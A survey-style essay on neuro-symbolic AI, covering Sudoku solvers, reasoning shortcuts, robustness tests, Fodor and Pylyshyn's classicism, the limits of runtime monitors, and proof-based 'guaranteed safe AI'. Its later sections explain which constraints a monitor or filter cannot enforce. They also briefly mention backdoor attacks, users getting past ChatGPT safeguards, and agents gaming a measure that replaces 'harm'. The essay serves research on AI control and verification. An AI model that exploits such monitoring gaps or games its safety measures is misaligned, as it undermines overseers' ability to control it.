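Harder puzzles also make reading errors more difficult to catch. Seventeen is the smallest number of clues that can determine a single solution. Removing any clue from a 17-clue puzzle therefore allows other solutions, each with a different digit in that clue's cell. So for every clue, at least one misreading leads to a complete, valid but wrong grid. If a clue is redundant, the other clues already determine its digit, so misreading it as another digit leaves no solution and the solver can detect the error.

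Neither Yang and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues report testing NeurASP on pictures of the harder boards. The closest evidence for a hybrid system comes from *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), where a network learned the rules of Sudoku as tables of costs. Those rules gave the correct solution for all 1,000 test boards with 17 clues. This result supports using explicit rules on hard puzzles, but it does not test whether a network can still recognise the digits when the pictures change.

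### Whether the evidence supports "requires"

Kong and colleagues write that a purely neural system would refute their claim if it broke the rules in fewer than 1% of cases on a preregistered test with shifted inputs. The system must not use a solver or checker at output time or have the rules built into its architecture. Recent neural solvers have come close to the 1% threshold.

*C-voting* (Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues, 2026) again drew 4,096 samples from AKOrN but kept the answer with the highest average confidence instead of the lowest energy. This solved 94.4% of the harder boards, cutting the failure rate from 10.5% to 5.6%. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of small identical units that exchange information only with their neighbours. The grid, trained only on boards with at least 31 clues, solved 66.1% of the harder boards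 in a single run and 98.5% when the researchers kept the most confident of 2,048 runs.

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports 99.3% of Sudoku boards solved, up from 85.7% with one attempt. The method solves 1,024 copies of each board with the digits relabelled and keeps the answer that best fits the network's predictions. The 0.7% error rate is below the threshold, but the criterion also requires a preregistered test on shifted inputs. The relabelling also relies on a known symmetry of Sudoku, so the method uses some knowledge of the rules.

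A larger shift can stop a network from working at all. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that two earlier neural solvers cannot be applied to boards larger than 9×9 without further training, because they have no representation for additional symbols such as "10". The paper's own solver, trained only on 9×9 boards, solved 95.5% of 4×4 boards. Exact solvers can fail too. Z3 completed only 42 of 100 puzzles in one set, but an exact solver that runs out of time returns no grid, whereas a network may return a wrong one.

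The theoretical arguments in *Position* do not prove that networks must fail. Kong and colleagues write that architecture alone cannot remove the violations without resolving whether P equals NP. But that question concerns how computing time grows with problem size, and there are finitely many 9×9 boards, so it does not rule out a network that solves all of them. CCN+ and CASPER also enforce yes-or-no constraints inside a network's output layer, although they do so by compiling explicit rules.

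The word "requires" is therefore justified for certificates, almost by definition, because certifying an answer here means checking it against the written rules. It is too strong as a prediction that neural solvers will keep breaking the rules at a substantial rate. Checking the output is still worthwhile, because checking a Sudoku grid takes less than a microsecond and even a network that is right 99.9% of the time gives a user no proof that a particular grid is correct.

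### New traffic rules for the same concepts

A Sudoku checker has no access to the meanings of the symbols. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, which evaluates the meanings a network gives to symbols separately from its final labels. Its tasks cover arithmetic, logic and driving, and its generators control which combinations of concepts appear in training.

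In one arithmetic task, the training pairs contained either two even digits or two odd ones. DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 94 out of 100 on the sums but only 6 on the digits. A tool in rsbench counts the possible shortcuts before training. For the rule "all three bits are 1", it counted 6 shortcuts with complete data and up to 336 with a single training example.

The driving task tests how the models perform when the rule changes. The models learn which actions are allowed in computer-generated traffic scenes. The researchers then apply the ambulance rule, which permits crossing a red light in an emergency. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs.

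| Model | Actions, original rule | Concepts | Actions, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic tensor network | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The concept bottleneck predicts concepts first and learns how to combine them into actions. It also received concept labels for about 700 images. CLIP is a model pretrained on images and their captions.

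DeepProbLog applies its rule exactly, so its drop of 18 points comes from concepts that were good enough for the old rule but not for the new one. The plain network lost 46 points, though its scores varied widely between runs. Neither it nor the network using CLIP contains a written rule that engineers could replace, yet the CLIP network lost only 9 points and had the highest score under the new rule. Its advantage therefore cannot come from explicit logic and more likely comes from broad pretraining.

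Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) later used the driving scenes to study deliberate manipulation. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, they found that a symbolic layer rejects manipulated predictions only when they conflict with its logic.

### Corrupted inputs and adversarial changes

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs, whereas rsbench's driving test changed the rule. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, they compared ordinary networks with hybrids that used the same basic network but passed its outputs to a program written in Scallop. They tested both on images corrupted by effects such as fog, blur and rotation, and on adversarial inputs, which contain small changes chosen to cause errors.

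In each cell below, the first number is for the ordinary network and the second is for the hybrid that kept the three most probable proofs. The last two columns show what percentage of its original accuracy each system lost.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Lost to corruption (%) | Lost to adversarial changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 97.5 / 97.8 | 48.3 / 35.3 | 18.1 / 6.6 |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3 / 96.3 | 58.4 / 47.9 | 99.1 / 10.4 |
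| Everyday objects | 77.2 / 71.3 | 19.6 / 18.7 | 97.2 / 94.3 |
| Leaves | 86.3 / 81.8 | 30.2 / 29.7 | 60.0 / 70.5 |
| Connected dots | 72.6 / 73.4 | – | 71.3 / 99.0 |
| Spoken words | 86.2 / 84.8 | – | 66.4 / 86.9 |

The hybrids did best on arithmetic, where the program supplies an operation that the ordinary network has to learn. Even so, the hybrid's accuracy on sums of three digits fell from 97.8% to about 63% on corrupted images. Blur can make a digit hard to recognise but doesn't affect the addition, so many of the wrong answers were correct sums of misread digits.

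Adding logic helped little in the other tests. On everyday objects, corruption reduced the hybrid's accuracy by a slightly smaller proportion than the ordinary network's, but the hybrid started lower and remained less accurate (58% against 62%). Adversarial changes harmed the hybrids more than the ordinary networks on leaves, connected dots and spoken words.

Results on the connected-dots task partly explain this. The system has to decide whether a line joins two dots, using a program whose input symbols are meant to represent the dots and the segments between them. When Richards and colleagues plotted those symbols, they found nearly the same pattern for every image. The network encoded its answer by switching a single dot on or off. The system's accuracy matched that of the ordinary network on normal images, but adversarial changes removed almost all of it. Still, this shortcut would have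 been harder to discover in a network without the symbols.

### Reworded logic problems

Text inputs can shift too. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) used 81 problems that ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Each problem had a second version that replaced the original nouns with implausible ones but kept the logic the same. They asked five language models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to translate the problem into formulas for the logic solver Prover9. They ran each method ten times per problem and used the most common answer.

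| Accuracy (%), original → reworded | Direct answer | Step by step | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85.2 → 44.4 | 87.7 → 61.7 | 60.5 → 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 → 65.4 | 87.7 → 86.4 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 → 48.1 | 92.6 → 72.8 | 60.5 → 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 → 72.8 | 92.6 → 90.1 | 69.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6 → 81.5 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 70.4 → 74.1 |

With the solver, accuracy never fell by more than five percentage points (four problems), and none of the changes was statistically significant. But step-by-step reasoning was more accurate for every model, even on the reworded problems, so the solver's steady accuracy doesn't mean it made few mistakes.

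Most of those mistakes come from translation. A model may use "Dog" in one formula and "CuteDog" in another, and the solver cannot infer that a cute dog is a dog. It then returns "uncertain", which follows correctly from the formulas it was given, but those formulas are wrong. In a separate analysis of 2,040 translations, Prover9 could not process 341. Bansal and colleagues sent the error messages back to the model, much as Kong and colleagues recommend. This feedback covered only whether the formulas were well formed. More translations then ran, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning.

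On a larger set of 204 problems, asking the models to reason before translating each sentence raised accuracy with the solver for all five, for example from 58.3% to 66.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. Step-by-step reasoning without a solver still scored higher, at 70.6% for that model. All five models are small by current standards, and stronger ones probably translate better, so the size of the gap may differ for them.

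### Evidence from systems in use

In all these experiments, researchers chose the shift, whether by removing clues, replacing a traffic rule, blurring images with software or swapping nouns. A deployed car may encounter several shifts at once, such as a dirty lens, a new camera, unfamiliar traffic lights and a city where people cross the road differently. There is little evidence on such natural shifts. Richards and colleagues noted in 2025 that very few studies had tested complete neuro-symbolic systems for robustness. Corallo and colleagues cite research by Rafanelli and others that found benefits under noisy data and labels, but those findings do not establish how a system behaves after months on the road.

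One reason for the gap is that checking whether the symbols are still correct takes more work than checking the constraints. People have to label pedestrians and traffic lights in images from the new conditions. Software can compute the satisfaction rate on new images without labels, and a hard layer fixes it at 100% anyway.

An easier way to detect a shift in the inputs is to record how often the hard layer changes a prediction. A sudden rise suggests that the inputs have shifted. A steady rate does not rule out a shift, because when the network misses a pedestrian entirely in fog, the layer has no conflict to correct.

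## Whether an output filter makes the system a classical symbol processor

A car with a hard output layer contains both a neural network and a program that applies written rules, and philosophers disagree about which of the two is the better model of thinking. Adding the layer may not make the whole car a classical system, one that thinks by manipulating structured symbols. Defenders of the classical view credit such systems with an orderliness that networks can lack. If the layer did make the whole car classical, engineers could expect that orderliness in how the car interprets a scene as well as in its final labels.

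### The classical criteria

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) set two conditions for a classical architecture. Complex representations must contain simpler ones as parts, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. The system's processes must also respond to that structure.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compared two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. This one operation handles "A and B", "C and D" and much longer expressions. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts corresponding to the "A" and "B" in its label, and the machine would run the same way with different labels.

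Fodor and Pylyshyn used this difference to explain systematicity, the fact that abilities to think come in related groups. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A classical system builds both thoughts from the same parts. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise one sentence without being able to say any other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that network architectures permit such gaps, so a designer could wire up a mind that infers P from premises with three or five parts but not from premises with two or four.

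A classical machine does not need explicit rules. Its whole program can be wired in, as long as the data it transforms are explicit symbols, so a written formula is not enough to make the car classical. A soft constraint does not prevent the car from being classical either. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no conflict between soft constraints and classical architecture, since a rule system can use continuous quantities to decide which rule to apply.

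### Implementing a classical system or replacing it

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposes that in intuitive thinking a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, none of which represents the concept on its own. On this view, exact laws exist only for the units, and rules about concepts describe the system approximately, much as Newtonian mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

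According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), Smolensky accepted that making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity, whereas classical systems are systematic almost automatically. His solution, the tensor product, multiplies a vector for each thing by a vector for its role. Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (2, −1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). Multiplying each number for John by each number for the lover gives (1, 1, 2, 2). Doing the same for the girl as loved one gives (2, −2, −1, 1). The sum, (3, −1, 1, 3), represents "John loves the girl". Swapping the roles gives (3, 1, 1, −3), which represents "the girl loves John". Simple arithmetic can recover the lover and the loved one from either sum.

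However, (3, −1, 1, 3) does not contain John's vector the way the sentence contains the word "John". In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of such a vector are not really present, so they cannot cause anything the system does.

If the objection fails, the network may be a new way to build a classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to that. An ordinary computer is also a network of simple switching elements, yet it processes its representations as a symbol machine. Smolensky wanted networks to replace classical theories. He denied that a symbolic program gives an exact and complete account of a network's behaviour, as it would if the network merely implemented that program.

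*Connectionist Languages of Thought* separates whether a network implements any system of structured mental symbols from whether it implements one that somebody had already designed. A network could do the first without the second. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argued that structured representation cannot be the main disagreement between classicists and connectionists, because connectionists had repeatedly built it into networks.

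Systematic behaviour does not show whether a system is a classical symbol processor. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) criticises the argument that the mind is classical because a classical system can explain such behaviour and a certain kind of network cannot, since another kind of network might explain it. For example, Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that two-layer perceptrons, an early kind of network, cannot compute "one or the other but not both", but networks with an extra layer can.

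Classical structure may not guarantee systematicity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic wiring, and Aizawa's reply that classicism has the same problem. For example, a symbol system that builds sentences from parts but allows "John" only before the verb could represent "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

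*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that neural networks still lack a human-like ability to recombine known parts. Better performance would weaken that claim, but it would not by itself satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an architecture that explains why someone who can think one thought can also think related ones.

### From a classical part to a classical whole

The argument for calling the filtered car classical has two premises and a conclusion:

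1. The output layer manipulates structured symbols.
2. The output layer is part of the system that controls the car.
3. Therefore, the system's cognition is classical.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on the layer. A grammar engine for JSON easily satisfies it, because the engine tracks lists within lists and treats a list the same way wherever it occurs. The car's layer is less clear. Its formula has structure, but the formula is the program, and the data are just three values for pedestrian, red light and stop. Those values can be read as the expression "pedestrian and no red light and go", which has meaningful parts, but the layer cannot build longer or nested expressions from them.

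In CASPER, the most clearly classical step happens before the network receives an image. Konathala and colleagues use signed resolution to derive the extra clauses the layer needs. This rule depends only on the form of the clauses, as Fodor and Pylyshyn require. When an image arrives, the layer only checks values against the prepared clauses and adjusts scores.

Premise 2 is true of the car as a machine, but the argument works only if the layer takes part in the car's thinking. Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition suggests that it does, since they count a level as cognitive if its states represent the world. "Pedestrian" and "stop" represent things in the world, so the layer is more than hardware.

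How much the symbolic layer affects the network's processing depends on where its results go. The car's filter edits labels after the network has finished interpreting the image, then sends them to the brakes. A token mask edits unfinished text, and the language model continues from the edited version. For mathematical proofs, Smolensky imagined a closer interaction in which intuition suggests steps and a rule interpreter verifies them. A rejected step would then affect where the search goes next.

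Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if any system with a classical part has classical cognition. That assumption would make every neural network on a digital computer classical, because the computer runs it by manipulating symbols. Smolensky pointed out that those symbols stand for activation values and connection strengths, not for the concepts of the task.

The filter's symbols stand for concepts of the task, so the comparison with the computer doesn't rule out the filter. But the comparison does show that a part's architecture characterises only the work that part does. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober gave the example of a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission test explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can. Similarly, a filter explains why all the car's outputs satisfy the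 constraint. But if the network outputs "pedestrian, no red light, stop" and the filter leaves it unchanged, only the network explains how the car recognised the pedestrian.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions concern how a system works, regardless of how it came to work that way, so training through the symbolic layer would matter if it left structured symbols, or processes that respond to them, in the network. In Smolensky's account of how practice might turn rules into intuition, a novice follows memorised rules step by step, and this experience trains connections that eventually produce the answer before the novice can recall the rule.

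In CASPER's removal experiment, by contrast, the network learned little of the constraint from training with the layer. But the sequence model in the NeSySy experiments rarely violated constraints that it had never been given. A network's outputs can therefore satisfy a rule without a symbolic layer, and this alone does not show whether the network has developed structured symbols of its own.

### Four ways to add a symbolic part

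Removing the symbolic part is a useful test of how much the system's abilities depend on it.

| Symbolic part | What remains without it | What it contributes to systematicity |
|---|---|---|
| Filter added after training | The original network, with the same abilities | Nothing, because it only excludes outputs |
| Layer used in training | A network that may have learned some of the rule | Possibly some practice, but no guarantee |
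| Reasoner between perception and answer | Concepts, but no answer | An explanation for inference, but not for perception |
| Solver that a model chooses to call | A model that can still answer | An explanation for the solver's own inferences |

A filter can make a lack of systematicity harder to notice. Suppose a network has separate outputs for "the van is ahead of the cyclist" and "the cyclist is ahead of the van", but every training image showed the van ahead. On an image with the cyclist ahead, it outputs 0.3 for "van ahead" and 0.01 for "cyclist ahead". Both round to 0, which is an ill-formed answer if one of them must be ahead.

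Engineers then add a conditioning layer that requires exactly one of the two statements to be true. "Van ahead" alone has a probability of 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297, and "cyclist ahead" alone has 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. After rescaling, the layer gives "van ahead" a probability of about 0.98. The output now satisfies the constraint, but it is wrong, and the network is no better at recognising a cyclist in front of a van.

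Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised a connectionist proposal for representing "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved" as two unrelated features, which meant a system could have one without the other. The two outputs about the van and the cyclist are unrelated in the same way. The constraint forbids certain combinations of them but does not give them any parts in common.

A layer used in training can help more if the network has a suitable design. In a logic tensor network, a single function Ahead(x, y) can take the vectors of any two objects. Swapping the van and the cyclist just swaps the inputs, so the network can represent both situations. Training on the rule "if x is ahead of y, then y is not ahead of x" may also improve its answers for the less familiar order. But the network could represent both orders without the rule, because the function takes two inputs.

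The case for calling a system classical is strongest when a reasoner sits between perception and answer. In the systems that Marconato and colleagues describe, a network extracts concepts from the input, and an inference layer derives the answer from them. If that layer is an addition program that can add 3 and 5, it can also add 5 and 3, even if the training data never included that order. Without the program, the system can recognise digits but not add them.

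The program's systematicity does not guarantee that its symbols have the right meanings. Marconato and colleagues note that a network trained on sums may swap the symbols for the left and right digits, since the swap does not change the sum. Similarly, a system trained on pictures labelled only "one of these two people loves the other" could swap the lover and the loved one without any training error. The reasoner would then conclude that the girl loves John whenever John loves the girl. The system would still be classical, because its operations respond to the form of the symbols, even though its conclusions would be systematically wrong.

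This division of labour is close to one of the options that Fodor and Pylyshyn left open to connectionists, in which networks explain some mental processes, such as statistical inference, but not thinking in general. Smolensky agreed that a hybrid could be useful in practice but saw theoretical problems, such as how the two parts would communicate and how following rules would turn into intuition with experience. He preferred to build the rule interpreter from the same kind of network as the intuition, which would make choosing a rule intuitive too.

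If a language model chooses when to call a solver, the solver contributes only to the problems the model sends it. The solver handles all formulas of the same form alike, but the model has to write them, and the model might translate "John loves the girl" correctly but reverse who loves whom in "the girl loves John". The model can also answer without the solver. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, the models were more accurate when they reasoned step by step than when they used Prover9.

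### The case for calling the hybrid classical

The best defence of calling the system classical starts from Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of architecture as the basic operations on a system's representational states. A hard output layer performs such an operation on every output. Functionalists, who define mental states and processes by what they do, would also say that it doesn't matter who added the layer or whether it is a separate program. If a region of the brain did the same job, most people would consider it part of the mind.

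The extended-mind view takes this further. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it at hand, can consult it easily, and trusts it. By these standards, a hard output layer counts as part of the system more clearly than a solver that a model calls only occasionally, because the layer runs every time and the car always acts on the result.

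These arguments give good reason to count the layer as part of the system, but counting it does not make the rest of the system classical. Otto's notebook supplies the address he needs, as an addition program supplies the sum. A filter is more like a companion who stops Otto from setting off for a closed museum. The companion may be part of how Otto gets around, but does not explain how he finds the open museums. Functionalists have particular reason to accept this reply, because it classifies the filter by what it does.

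A defender could respond that a strict enough filter supplies the answer itself. A proper Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so a layer that keeps the clues fixed and always returns a valid grid solves the puzzle even when the network's outputs are random. The difference between a filter and a reasoner is therefore a matter of degree that depends on how much choice the constraint leaves to the network.

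The same layer can be a filter for one label and a reasoner for another. Suppose the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the layer accepts the network's outputs for those two labels before it sets "stop". Those labels and the rule then determine whether the car stops, so the layer derives that decision as a reasoner would, although the network alone recognises the pedestrian.

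## Which behaviour a written constraint can guarantee

A filter has to decide about each output using only a record of the run so far. That record doesn't include how the run will end or what the system would have done with a different input, so there are some constraints a filter cannot enforce, even with a perfect formula and unlimited computing time.

### Violations that a monitor can catch in time

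Shields mostly enforce safety properties, such as "never exceed 30 km/h". A run violates a safety property at an identifiable moment and cannot undo the violation afterwards. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined liveness properties as those that any partial run can still go on to satisfy. "Eventually arrive" is a liveness property, since a car might still arrive however long it has been stuck.

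Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, a program is totally correct if it never finishes with a wrong answer (safety) and eventually finishes (liveness). A token mask for JSON guarantees only the safety part, because the model may never finish the text.

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes only one run, so it cannot enforce anything that depends on other runs. It cannot allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the program may stop before those steps happen. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

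One of his examples is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the seller's program tries to do next except deliver the service. The monitor can't make the program deliver, because a program that stops doesn't violate any safety property.

Halting a program cannot enforce some safety properties either. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is violated at an identifiable moment, but time keeps passing after the program halts, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the limit is ten program steps instead, halting is enough.

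Monitors that can hold back or insert actions can enforce more properties than monitors that can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied such monitors in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They required a monitor to be sound, so that everything it lets out obeys the property, and transparent, so that it leaves valid runs unchanged. They proved that these monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties. For instance, a monitor could hold a payment until the delivery has gone through. This works only for actions that can be delayed, such as sending an email, and not for actions like braking a car, which can't wait until the monitor has seen the rest of the drive.

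A shield also has a model of the environment, but it still cannot control some events. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A car's filter can stop the car from accelerating, so it can enforce "do not accelerate while the network outputs pedestrian". It cannot enforce "no collisions", because it cannot stop a pedestrian from stepping into the road.

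### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose a filter in a hospital's chatbot blocks every reply that mentions a positive test result. Each remaining reply is harmless on its own. But the chatbot answers when a patient's result is negative and gives no reply when it is positive, and this difference between the two runs lets someone who gets no reply infer the result.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the name "hyperproperty" to a property of a whole set of runs. One example is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with secret access don't affect what other users observe. Another is a limit on the average response time over all runs, since whether a five-second delay is acceptable depends on all the other delays.

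A filter removes some of a program's possible runs. This can never break a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty, which constrains the set of runs as a whole. For example, a program might output 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing at random, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If a filter removes every run in which the output differs from the secret, the program reveals the secret every time, even though each remaining run was acceptable before.

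Engineers can sometimes get around this by enforcing a stricter safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule prevents the program from leaking the file in a message, but it also blocks harmless messages sent after the read.

Equal treatment raises the same difficulty, because one refused loan does not show whether a bank discriminates. If the requirement is that two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision, software can run the network on both versions of an application and compare the results before answering. Equal approval rates for men and women are harder to enforce, because no single pair of decisions violates that requirement. Robustness is also a requirement of this kind. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal languages for such requirements and methods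 for checking and monitoring them.

A rule against lying cannot be checked from the words alone, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar rule, that an AI system must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require reliably extracting the system's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands how the network works.

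| Requirement | Evidence needed to recognise a violation | What a filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every finished reply is valid JSON | One reply | Enforce it with a token mask |
| The car never exceeds 30 km/h | One moment | Enforce it, if the filter can always limit the speed |
| The agent finishes its task | No partial run is enough | Enforce a deadline, if a fallback can always meet it |
| Replies reveal nothing about a secret | Several runs | Enforce a stricter rule, such as sending nothing |
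| Applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision | Two runs | Run both versions and compare |
| The assistant never lies | A reply and the system's beliefs | Enforce a substitute, such as "quote only from the database" |

### From a satisfied constraint to good behaviour

Even when a filter can enforce a constraint, the step from "the constraint holds" to "the system behaves well" needs five premises:

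1. Enforcement is correct, so no violating output gets past the filter.
2. The symbols are grounded, so "pedestrian" is true when there is a pedestrian.
3. The model of the environment is right, if the filter relies on one.
4. The filter covers every channel through which the system can act.
5. The constraint captures its purpose.

Engineers can prove that enforcement is correct, as Konathala and colleagues did for the CASPER algorithm. They can also prove properties of the underlying software. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, cite the operating system kernel seL4, whose developers proved its properties with enormous effort. According to Schneider, the program must also be unable to alter the monitor's records or hide steps from it. Proofs about software still assume that the hardware works as intended, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken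 into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

Grounding has to be tested on labelled examples, for the reasons that reasoning shortcuts illustrate. The environment model also needs testing, and small errors in it add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

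(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guarantee is 90.5% after 100 seconds, but only 2.7% after an hour, or 36,000 steps. The car may be much safer than that, since a wrong model does not always lead to an accident, but the proof does not show that it is. A guarantee of 99% for one hour needs an ε of about 1 in 3.6 million. To support that figure with 95% confidence, engineers would need nearly 11 million steps without a model error, or about 300 hours of driving. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that test conditions match those in use. The system itself can change those conditions, for example if people start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars.

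Engineers can prove that a constraint covers every relevant action only in a closed system. For example, the designers of sLua could list every function through which a script affects the game. On an ordinary computer, a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if engineers have identified every way to send one, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system.

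Engineers have to judge whether a constraint captures its purpose. They can derive consequences from the formula, try it on particular scenarios or build a prototype, and any surprise may expose a mistake. But no proof can show that the formula matches what was intended, because nobody has written the intention down in full. Sudoku is a rare exception, since the whole purpose of its constraint is to enforce the written rules.

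### Proof as a way to control powerful AI

A research programme called guaranteed safe AI aims to establish as many of these premises as possible mathematically. Tegmark and Omohundro start from the fact that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. Even the most intelligent system can't prove a false theorem, so people can check its proofs and use them without trusting the system.

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and a small, simple checker verifies the proof before the program runs. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical devices. A machine that makes DNA, for instance, would not run without a proof that the product is safe. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs, while people would keep control of the specification. They expect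 the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify.

In 2023 they thought the hard steps were generating verified code and proofs. AI has since become far better at mathematics, as its recent results on circuits for the permanent show, so their optimism about finding proofs looks well founded. But being able to find proofs doesn't tell us what the specification should require.

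Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may provide a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure instead of certainty. They use "safety" in the everyday sense, so a specification may include liveness properties and hyperproperties. Verification can handle these in principle because it analyses everything a program could do, whereas Schneider's monitors observe a single run.

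They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within ten years if built in the 1870s. Better theory has since helped cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports the use of theory more than the use of proof, because engineers design bridges with estimates and safety margins.

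One design for an autonomous car partly accounts for imperfect models. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup controller if they do not. The backup maintains a smaller set of core safety rules, because turning off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

Later work has focused on the world model. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) observes that current methods for verifying agents during training assume an accurate model, require full knowledge of the environment's dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. These assumptions do not hold in open-ended settings, where guarantees matter most. Delgrange proposes agents that learn a model and keep track of where it is reliable. For example, a warehouse delivery robot's model might predict that a shortcut is safe, even though the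 robot has rarely been there and has no data on the forklifts that use it. The verifier should then mark the route as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and offers no evidence yet that such agents work.

### Objections about models and harms

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software for testing programs, favours formal verification as one method among several. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and that this effort might be better spent working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the 2024 position paper, counts the talk among the two most substantive critiques.

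Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate models must be possible. That does not follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan. A capable agent can also correct its course as it goes instead of predicting everything beforehand. They are more persuasive when they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a written model opens those assumptions to criticism, though the assumptions may still be false.

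Hatfield-Dodds also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that guarantees for neural networks often rest on simplified assumptions or expensive computation. These are strong objections to verifying the network itself, but they matter less if the verifier checks only the outputs, which Dalrymple and colleagues also allow.

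An older criticism, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Missing data are a more pressing problem. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

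Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would require knowledge of biology far beyond what exists. Dalrymple and colleagues list a narrower goal as achievable: a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Engineers can specify this with a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for how close a match has to be. The machine would then block a known virus, but a new one with an unfamiliar sequence could pass.

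Some harms are hard to specify even with perfect knowledge of the facts. People disagree about whether a piece of advice harmed someone, and the same advice can help one person and hurt another. Engineers can replace "harm" with something measurable, but an agent may then game the measure. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and conclude that a specification for a powerful planner may have to be very accurate.

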